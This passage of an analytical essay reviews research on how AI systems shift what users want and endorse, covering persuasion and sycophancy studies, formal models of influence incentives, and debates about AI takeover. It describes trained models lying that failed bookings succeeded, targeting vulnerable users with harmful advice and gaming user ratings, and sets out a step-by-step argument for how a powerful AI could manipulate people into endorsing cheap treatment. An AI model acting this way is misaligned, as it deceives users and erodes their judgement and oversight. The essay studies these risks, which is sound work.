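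| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4%, then 31.9% | 82.1%, then 76.5% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how people would have changed over a month without it. But the non-personal group hardly changed, which suggests that the changes came from talking about personal matters and not just from getting used to the software. Willingness to choose a human fell significantly more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but not significantly more in the open-ended group, which is nearest to ordinary use.

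The analysis included fewer than 40 percent of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who keep up a daily chat for a month may be unusually receptive to it. The results are also self-reports, and nobody checked whom participants actually confided in.

Shi and colleagues looked for features of the conversations that correlated with the change. The odds that a participant would choose AI at the end nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated their feelings. This doesn't show that validation caused the preference, because people who confide more will naturally receive more of it.

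This study measured a first-order desire: whom people want to talk to. Some of the 43.2 percent may be content with their new preference, like Frankfurt's willing addict, and others may wish they still turned to their friends, but both groups would give the same survey answers.

### Opinions picked up while writing

AI can also change what people think while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

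Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led a larger follow-up, which appeared in 2026. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the attitudes of its 2,582 participants moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Rahman and colleagues note that the same suggestions had less effect when shown as ordinary text. This fits their own finding that talking to a model moved people more than reading did.

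The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the results don't show that ordinary autocomplete has the same effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies how people write with an opinionated assistant, describes such a tool as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. But somebody could easily build one. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 study and its successor, called deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American.

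Some changes of opinion last long after the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that personalized conversations with GPT-4 durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Rahman and colleagues also cite work in which AI-written messages had lasting effects on people's politics. Teng and colleagues describe another experiment, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade.

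All of this research measured beliefs and opinions on public questions. Beliefs may last longer than value priorities because people can remember a fact or an argument and use it again, though no study here compared the two directly. Beliefs can also influence which desires people endorse. If Ana comes to believe that her friends invite her only out of politeness, she will probably find it easier to approve of wanting to stay in.

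### Do people notice?

In the moral judgement study, participants rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about cats and dogs. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That goes a little too far, because participants weren't asked whether the chatbots had an agenda, and a person can notice the influence without minding it.

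Rahman and colleagues asked people to rate the models on seven measures, including trust, likeability and intelligence. Together, these ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which wasn't statistically significant. So people's opinion of a model was a poor guide to how much it had affected them. The writing experiments offer more direct evidence, as most participants in the 2026 study didn't realize the assistant had influenced them.

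According to Scientific American, the Cornell team told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but both groups' attitudes still shifted.

Warnings worked better in the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified items with advice from a biased AI. Those who had learned that the AI could be wrong made fewer mistakes and were less likely to copy its bias. In one of the three experiments, though, they still followed its errors while it was advising them, and the warning helped only later, when they worked alone. Classification tasks also have right answers, so a person who doubts the AI can check its advice. It is much harder to check whether one has been too lenient about a manager who promotes his relatives.

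The most successful method, tested in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), was an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People's beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without the interface. General warnings do less, perhaps because they leave people to work out which sentences to distrust, although the experiments used different topics and tasks. Rosa knew that her brother was campaigning, which gave her the same advantage over Ana.

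Suspicion of an AI can protect people against influence without improving their judgement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, so their suspicion left their beliefs further from expert opinion.

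### What users approve of

If people often fail to notice an influence, their approval is weak evidence of whether it was good for them. Research on flattering chatbots also suggests that people may approve more of systems that affect them badly.

Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a model more when it took their side, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews related experiments in which agreeable models left people with more extreme attitudes, more certainty and a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. In personal conflicts, people became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also thought the flattering models were less biased.

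*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people widely value truthfulness in principle but can reward agreement in their ratings. This looks like a conflict between levels of desire, in which people enjoy hearing that they're right but would prefer to want the truth. This interpretation is only a guess, because the evidence on what people value and what they reward comes from different studies.

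The largest study of actual use comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, so that people didn't have to read users' chats. Among other things, it looked for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. In a typical serious case, a user keeps asking whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable, Claude calls the partner toxic or manipulative and tells the user to leave, and the user accepts the verdict without much thought.

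Severe cases occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. When moderate cases and two related problems (distorted beliefs and handing over personal decisions) were also counted, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent for those about software development. In the conversations about value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely pushed back.

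A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. For example, a person who asks for moral advice may get good advice and agree with it for her own reasons. Sharma and colleagues also searched the 1.5 million conversations for signs that users had ended up with judgements that weren't authentically theirs, and found none. But their method could detect this only if the user recognized the harm within the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. It would miss Ana, who has no regrets in autumn. The more completely an AI changes what someone endorses, the less likely such a method is to detect the change.

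The classifications are also approximate. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average for all three kinds of problem. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, which is unsurprising because those signs were often expressions of regret.

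Only people who chose to leave a rating are in this sample, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Some may simply like having someone else decide. Even with those limits, the ratings give no support to the idea that users will flag a conversation that puts their values at risk. (Developers have long used people's ratings in training, which raises the separate question of what the models learn from them.)

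A rating may also depend on what the person wanted before the conversation. Shi and colleagues found that people who asked for an AI and got one felt more empathy from it than people who asked for a human but got an AI. Yet a language model given the transcripts scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups.

### Measuring what people want to want

Of this work, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) probably comes closest to examining endorsement. It separates how much people like AI help from which changes to their writing they would accept, but it studies how readers see the writer, not the writer's desires.

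An experiment on second-order desires wouldn't need new technology. It would be wise to begin with a minor habit, such as watching short videos in the evening, because the Cornell results suggest that researchers can't count on undoing an influence by explaining it afterwards. Participants would first keep a diary for two weeks, noting how they spent each evening and how they felt about it the next morning. They would then answer three kinds of question:

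- How much do you want to watch short videos tonight?
- If you could choose how much you wanted to watch them, would you want it more, less or about the same?
- When are you best placed to judge that: alone in the morning, after talking to a friend, or while talking to an AI?

The answers would measure the first-order desire, the second-order desire and the person's idea of good reflection.

Next, everyone would go into one of four groups at random. In the first, an AI would discuss the whole diary fairly. In the second, it would bring up only the entries that made the videos look good, and in the third, only those that made them look bad. The fourth group would reread their diaries and write about them without AI. Because people's starting answers wouldn't determine which way the AI pushed them, regression to the mean would affect all the groups alike.

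The diaries would also show whether endorsement depends on anything besides the AI's influence. With a fair AI, people should mostly come to approve of wanting their evenings of videos if they had enjoyed them, but not if they had felt worse the next day. If people in the one-sided groups adopted the AI's view whatever their own diaries said, we could learn very little from their approval except which group they had been in.

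The researchers would repeat the questions straight afterwards, the next morning, after two weeks and after three months, on a plain form with no AI present. The next-morning round matters because the value priorities faded so quickly in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Participants could also set a binding limit on their viewing for the following month, like the phone limits that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered. Among participants who wanted the videos more than before, those who set a limit would look like the unwilling addict, while those who declined might be willing addicts or might just dislike limits.

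Asking people about their second-order desires can create those desires, as the lawyer's colleague did with one question about her career. A fifth group should therefore talk to one of the one-sided AIs but answer the questions about what they want to want only at the end. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.3, that is about 180 people per group, or 900 across all five. If about one in nine dropped out, as in the Hong Kong study, the researchers would have to recruit around 1,000.

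At the end, participants in the one-sided groups would see the diary entries that the AI had left out and say whether they still approved of the change. Their answers to the third question would help interpret that response. If a participant had come to think that she judges best while talking to the AI, her continued approval might rest on a standard the AI had given her. If her idea of good reflection hadn't changed since the start, and she still approved after seeing the whole diary, her approval would no longer depend on which entries the AI had selected.

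## Can an AI be trained so that it gains nothing from changing endorsements?

A model that learns from people's approval can raise its score by doing more of what they already approve of, or by changing what they approve of. Whether changing their approval raises the score depends on whose approval counts and when they give it. Designers determine both when they choose a training objective, sometimes without noticing.

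Most training methods treat a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Micah Carroll and four colleagues dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can help to change it. The model has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
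- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects their judgement, including values, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ gives to that step.

People can also score steps that would happen to them when they are in a different state of mind. In spring, Ana may have firm views about how the companion should treat her in autumn, but by autumn she may disagree with those views.

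A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. To decide whether a policy influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare it with π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing. The inaction baseline is how the person's values would have developed under π_noop. If ξ^θ stands for the sequence of mental states the person goes through, a policy influences them when

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

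An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it moves the person off their baseline. If one of the best policies kept the person on their baseline, the AI would lose nothing by choosing it. The definition is deliberately broad and includes objectives whose best policies change people only as a side effect.

The baseline is harder to define in practice, since a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

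### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns +10 to each step at which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 to seeing more and −100 to going without. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

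Suppose the AI collects, at each step, the score that Bob would give at that moment. The first conspiracy video costs it 100 points, because natural Bob is still the judge. Each later one earns 100. Over *H* steps, the totals are:

- Always showing conspiracies: −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)
- Always doing nothing: 10*H*

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 points, against 0 for showing conspiracies. Over three, showing conspiracies leads by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing as more steps are added. Natural Bob objects as strongly as the scale allows, but for the AI his objection is only an initial loss of points.

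Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist requires adding up scores from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale, which philosophers dispute. Natural Bob could protect himself by reporting −1,000,000 instead of −100, but the other Bob could then raise his figures, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Their Theorem 1 extends the point beyond Bob. It concerns a person with two possible sets of values and an AI that can irreversibly move them from the first to the second. The AI again collects the person's score at each step. If the average score per step after the change can beat the best average available without it by any fixed margin, then the AI has an influence incentive when its horizon, the number of steps whose scores it counts, is long enough. This is because any points the AI loses in making the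 change are lost once, while the gain recurs at every later step. If a companion lost 500 points winning Ana over and then earned one extra point an evening, it would make up the loss after 500 evenings. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular training method would discover such a plan.

Designers could shorten the AI's planning horizon, and an AI that planned only two steps ahead would not influence Bob. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away but erodes readers' trust in the site over time, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon can, however, allow slower strategies, such as getting people addicted.

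### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring. They try each on Bob, on clickbait, and on a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI can persuade him to become one, but he will then dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

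| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob, over three or more steps | Derek | Clickbait or news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment, θ_t | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | The person at the end, θ_H | Shows conspiracies | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person at the start, θ_0 | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
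| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | θ_t, but the AI must keep to the inaction baseline | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | θ_t, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version chosen by designers, θ* | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
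| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The real-time objective stops the AI from pursuing an ambition someone has lost at the expense of how they feel now, so it protects Derek. It doesn't protect Bob, for the reason already given. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using this objective, because each click records what the user wanted at that moment.

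Letting the final self do the scoring has some appeal, because people often judge better in hindsight, and it allows for things they learn to appreciate. But it gives earlier selves no say. The AI would change Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because the changed Bob would score what it had just done. It would make Derek a poet and then let him stop at the last step, so that he still dreams of poetry when he scores those years. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

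If hindsight is easy to corrupt, designers might instead judge outcomes by the initial self, whose values the AI hasn't touched. This protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values, the policy that scores best keeps him one and pulls him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because a locked-in Bob will probably give the same answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar objection to personalized assistants that aim at a user's current preferences without allowing for change.

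The initial objective also doesn't always preserve the values it starts from. Derek originally rates a poet's life highly, so the AI pushes him into it. His values change, and the AI keeps him there. He is miserable at every step, even though his life is going well by his original values.

The natural-shift objective avoids some lock-in by letting the judge change as the person would have changed without the AI. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so an AI trained on this objective would still make him a poet. The objective also gives the AI no credit for any improvement in someone's values that wouldn't have happened without it.

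Under the constrained objective, the AI may serve people's current wishes only through policies that leave their values on the baseline. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples it also leaves the AI nothing to do. A therapy chatbot that could never change how a patient saw things would be close to useless.

A myopic AI can't plan a long campaign to change what someone endorses, because it considers only the next step. It still chooses clickbait, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them. It is also less capable, and designers can't always tell whether a system is truly myopic.

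With the privileged objective, the designers choose which version of the person is the right one. Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to specify that version. The results may be good if the designers choose well, but they must decide whose values are right before training starts. Derek's case also shows that serving a chosen set of values can mean moving the person away from those values.

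Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective themselves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that version θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Natural Bob and conspiracy-theorist Bob each hold a veto, so the AI does nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test and would often be the only thing it recommended.

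It can also allow influence that looks bad. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one short of his target, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes. But Charlie scored his days at −1 before the AI made him anxious, and he scores them at −5 afterwards. Each version compares amounts of water while holding its own level of worry fixed, so none scores the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting them score changes in their own values.

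### Bob, Diana and what they want to want

Another case makes that suggestion more attractive. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energized, she will want the AI to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no objective that depends only on the numbers can produce both results. Designers could add the missing information to the model, but they would have to anticipate everything that might matter.

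Asking Bob and Diana about their second-order desires might be enough to tell them apart. Diana may wish she felt like exercising, while Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. Ashton and Franklin object to remedies that try to prevent every shift in preferences, because people welcome some shifts. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask that person before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and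 let them disown it.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. But they admit that a recommender could aim to change the meta-preferences, and would then have the user's approval to change all the others. They leave open how easy it would be to change meta-preferences. Setting θ* to Bob's idealized preferences wouldn't avoid the difficulty because, as Franklin and colleagues pointed out, those also depend on his meta-preferences.

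A two-level version of Bob's case, which is not in Carroll and colleagues' paper and uses invented numbers, shows how the incentive returns. Suppose Bob already craves conspiracy videos but disapproves of the craving. The AI earns points only for serving desires that he endorses at the time:

- An ordinary evening without conspiracy videos earns 10.
- An evening of conspiracy videos costs 100 while Bob disapproves of wanting them.
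- The same evening earns 100 once he approves of wanting them.
- An evening of conversation about how open-minded people question official stories earns 0.

If the AI could affect only Bob's craving, it would gain nothing by strengthening it. However badly he wanted the videos, the AI would still lose 100 points for each evening he spent watching them. Using his second-order desire as the target removes the original incentive.

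Now suppose that five evenings of conversation bring Bob to approve of the craving permanently. Over *H* evenings, the AI would earn 100(*H* − 5) by talking first and showing videos afterwards, and 10*H* by giving him ordinary evenings. Over five evenings, the ordinary ones earn more, 50 to 0. Over six, talking first earns more, 100 to 60. Once Bob approves of the craving, every video serves a desire he endorses, so the AI never breaks its rule. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for this kind of thing, in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences.

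Stable endorsements help less than one might hope. If Bob's approval takes *k* evenings to change, the AI gains from the conversation whenever *H* is greater than 10*k*/9. Even if his endorsement took ten times as long to change, with *k* at 50, the AI would gain once *H* reached 56 evenings, which is only eight weeks. Because Bob doesn't change back, Theorem 1 also covers this kind of case, with endorsements in place of ordinary preferences.

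Designers could add a third condition, that Bob must approve of how his mind changed. If the AI can influence that approval too, *k* grows but the incentive remains. Asking for his approval before the first conversation would protect him better, as long as the AI told him honestly how the conversation was likely to change his mind.

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on the AI and don't reward it for satisfying them. One limit concerns "inner coherence", meaning how far the levels of a person's preferences agree. The companion could have reduced Ana's conflict in spring by helping her to see her friends, or by talking her out of wishing she wanted to see them. Both would count as greater coherence, so this limit can favor the second, which it should prevent.

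Their limit on influence is more useful here. For each time *t*, Δ(*t*) is the distance between the average preferences expected under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. The AI must keep each distance below a maximum and their sum within a budget. The baseline could be inaction or, for an educational system, a human tutor. A tight budget would stop the AI before Bob came to approve of his craving, whether or not he minded the conversations. It would also stop some changes that people would be glad of. Because the formula compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to make Bob a fanatical believer or a fanatical debunker might stay within both limits.

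Kanwal and Tran would also forbid the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. Ana's companion could have broken that rule even though everything it told her was true. Her friend cancelled six of twenty plans. If Ana guessed fifteen after months of reminders, the companion would have broken the rule, but somebody would have to ask her for the number to find out.

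### What models have learned from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on its users' ratings. The experiments used small models that are now old, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When simulated users wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, the model learned to encourage them. When users were undecided about doing something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

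The booking task comes closest to changing desires. Users asked the model to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model sometimes lied that the booking had gone through. It also learned to make users doubt that they wanted the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York, since users who no longer want to fly are easier to satisfy when the booking fails.

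In the therapy setting, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2 percent of users would reward harmful advice. It identified them from cues in their backgrounds and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on those tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking. Models that wrote out their reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an AI's own account of its motives isn't enough to establish that it treated the user well.

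These experiments show that a model can learn to exploit approval when it can get that approval quickly. They don't show the long campaigns that Theorem 1 describes, because most conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The simulated ratings were also exploitable by design, and nobody measured whether users' second-order desires changed.

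In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict when people would put a heart on a chatbot's message, which they did about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and the other weights were fixed. In a live test on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the middle weight and by 28 percent with the highest. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

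When Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the chatbot began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often gave hearts as they closed a conversation, so it had learned to produce farewells. This trick can get hearts without changing anyone's values. The experiment measured reactions, so it can't show whether users' desires changed as well.

Training on more careful judgements than users' ratings may create less pressure to change what users endorse. Sharma and colleagues, who found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk, also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Theirs was trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over the user's judgement, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and kept the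 one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Choosing among 32 replies is much weaker than full training, and the prompts were artificial. Still, the preference model didn't favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, although it didn't discourage them either.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over different lengths of time. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise the model for it. This should expose a trick like the farewells more easily than one total score would. A sincere change of mind is harder to catch, because Ana's behaviour in autumn is consistent with her being well served.

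### Taking the payoff away

Other researchers have tried to remove the gain from influence by changing the objective itself, most simply by adding a penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalized a recommender for shifting users' preferences in unnatural ways. Ashton and Franklin explain that "natural" shifts were defined as those that would follow from seeing random recommendations. They like the reasoning but not the definition, and random recommendations are an odd stand-in for life without a recommender.

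The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose Bob's AI loses λ points for every step that begins with his values off the baseline. Always showing conspiracies then earns 100(*H* − 2) − λ(*H* − 1). With λ at 80, this beats doing nothing once the horizon exceeds 12 steps, but with λ at 90 or more it never does. To set the penalty, designers would therefore need to know roughly how much the AI stood to gain. A penalty of 90 would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because her numbers are the same.

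Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) took a different approach, called path-specific objectives. An AI's action can raise its score directly, because the person likes the result, or indirectly, by changing what the person likes. Under a path-specific objective, the AI gets no credit for gains made through the indirect path. Bob's AI would be scored on what natural Bob thinks of each video, so it would gain nothing by changing what Bob likes.

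The AI might still change Bob by accident. Natural Bob may love documentaries about real cover-ups, and a year of them could leave him suspicious of everything. The AI would have scored its points by showing him what natural Bob already likes, and changed him anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly to include such cases. They note that Farquhar and his co-authors' own simulated recommender shows that unintended side effects can't be assumed harmless.

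Designers can also make the AI learn its target from evidence it can't alter. Everitt and colleagues (2021) showed that a recommender loses its incentive to manipulate users if it serves the preferences they would have had without it. For Ana, the evidence might be the answers she gave before she installed the companion and data on how similar people change without one. The companion would gain nothing by altering her later answers, because they wouldn't affect its score.

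But if Ana's later answers have no effect on the score, she can't correct the companion when she changes her mind for good reasons. Being able to consult the actual person was one of the main attractions of endorsement-based care. Yet as long as the score follows her current endorsement, the companion can gain by changing what she endorses.

One compromise would let Ana's current refusals stop the companion but give it no points for her current approval. If she told it to stop prompting her to call her friends, it would stop. This would remove the reward for winning her over. But the companion would still be scored by her values in spring and would lose points for each missed prompt, so it would gain by talking her out of refusing. Designers would have to give back the points it lost when she refused, so that its score was the same whichever answer she gave.

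Even a perfect training objective doesn't govern how a company chooses which version to release. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with real users' reactions to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and they recommend using it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Suppose a company trains twenty companions, none of which gains anything by changing its users, and releases the one that people love most. The twenty will still differ in their side effects, and one that happens to make people easier to please is more likely to be released to Ana.

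## Could a much more capable AI obtain endorsement for almost anything?

A company can withdraw an AI companion that changes its users too much, but nobody could do the same to an AI that had taken control of most of the world's resources and could predict people better than they predict themselves. If such an AI were indifferent to people, their endorsement wouldn't protect them. If it cared about them a little, their endorsement might matter to it, but so would how easily it could change what they endorse.

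### Would any kindness survive?

Christiano and Soares debated largely whether an AI that seized power would care so little about people that it would kill them all. Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend some share of one's resources, even as little as a trillionth, on what weaker beings want. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no kindness at all.

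He argued that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Human values are messy, and an AI with similarly messy values would have many chances to end up with a little kindness. Training would put almost no pressure on the AI to lose so small an amount. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and treating people well benefits them during training.

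*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the point about imitation. It reports that the text used early in a model's training affects how well the model behaves later, and that further training weakens this effect without removing it. But the effect works in both directions, so a model could also pick up bad behaviour from that text.

Keeping people alive would also take little of an AI's time and resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He thinks it perhaps 85 percent likely that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from trade with others who care about humans. One reader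 put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and both figures are guesses.

An AI might not spare Earth even if doing so took very little of its resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares asking an AI to give up Earth's share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison is a good reply to people who expect an AI to spare Earth simply because it would lose so little, but a weaker one to Christiano, who argued that the AI might want to spare Earth.

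Yudkowsky has also traced human kindness to about ten accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano replied that if ten separate things each made humans kinder, kindness probably isn't a fluke, and other minds could become kind in other ways. He conceded that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

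Soares's main objection was that an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which people wouldn't like. He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who want to conserve nature might remove its cruellest parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might similarly edit them. It might also let humanity develop but keep nudging it towards the AI's own odd preferences. These are illustrations, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to care even this much.

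The polite behavior of current chatbots doesn't settle the dispute. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that friendly answers to questions about friendliness are weak evidence, because models sometimes do harmful things that they readily describe as wrong. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models, and accepts that these models are therefore no evidence either way.

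The two sides' views were closest on whether an AI might spare people but treat them in ways they don't want, which neither side was mainly arguing about. A reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of some nastier human trait, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI could quite plausibly care about what happens to people in ways that conflict with their own preferences. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

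### The cheapest route to a sincere yes

When Christiano said that a kind helper would stop if the creatures hated its plan, Soares answered that they might never hate it. They might endorse each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. If the AI also has better uses for its resources, this becomes an argument about cost:

1. The AI has other goals, and whatever it spends on people is no longer available for those goals.
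2. It cares slightly that people endorse how it treats them, and any sincere endorsement satisfies this concern, whatever produced it.
3. People could come to endorse many ways of being treated, including some that would cost the AI much less than what they would choose now.
4. The AI can predict which influences would bring them to that point, and can supply those influences cheaply.
5. When several options satisfy its concern equally well, it takes the one that costs its other goals least.
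6. It therefore leads people to endorse a cheap way of being treated, and then treats them that way.

Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, but that keeping people only as uploads, minds running on computers, might take about a trillionth. If we take both figures at face value, an AI could use 99.9 percent fewer resources by persuading people to live as software. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, but not if people consent to becoming uploads. An AI that spent thirty years talking people into uploading would fall between these cases, and he would have to decide whether their consent was informed.

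The third step doesn't require that people can be led to endorse anything whatever. Let *c* be the cost of the treatment people would endorse now, *d* the cost of a cheaper one, and *p* the cost of persuading them to accept it. The AI gains whenever

*d* + *p* < *c*,

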